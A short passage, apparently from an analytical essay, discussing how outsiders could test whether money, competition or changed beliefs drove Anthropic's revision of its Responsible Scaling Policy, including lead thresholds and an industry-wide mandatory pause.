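Even a clear result would not establish which explanation is right. Suppose Anthropic restores a strong commitment within a year of its share sale, and we think the probability of this was 0.5 if money drove the original change, 0.2 if competition did and 0.3 if changed beliefs did. If we started from the version of the calculation that favors competition, each explanation would then have a probability of about a third.

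We could test the role of competition more directly if a lab gained a clear lead. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old RSP started from strong safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals lacked them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. If competition was the main driver, a large lead should result in a real delay. But it is hard to tell when a lead is large enough, and Karnofsky says the promises about competitors mostly signal intentions. Outsiders could set a threshold in advance, such as a six-month lead on an agreed set of tests, so that the lab isn't the only judge.

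A rule that bound every lab would test Anthropic's sincerity and also let researchers compare how the labs responded. If competition was the main obstacle to pausing, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should be about equally willing to accept a mandatory pause. If the main obstacle was the need for money, the labs with the largest unpaid computing bills should ask for the most exemptions. The rule would have to cover foreign developers, because a lab with unregulated rivals could still cite competition as its reason for refusing to pause.
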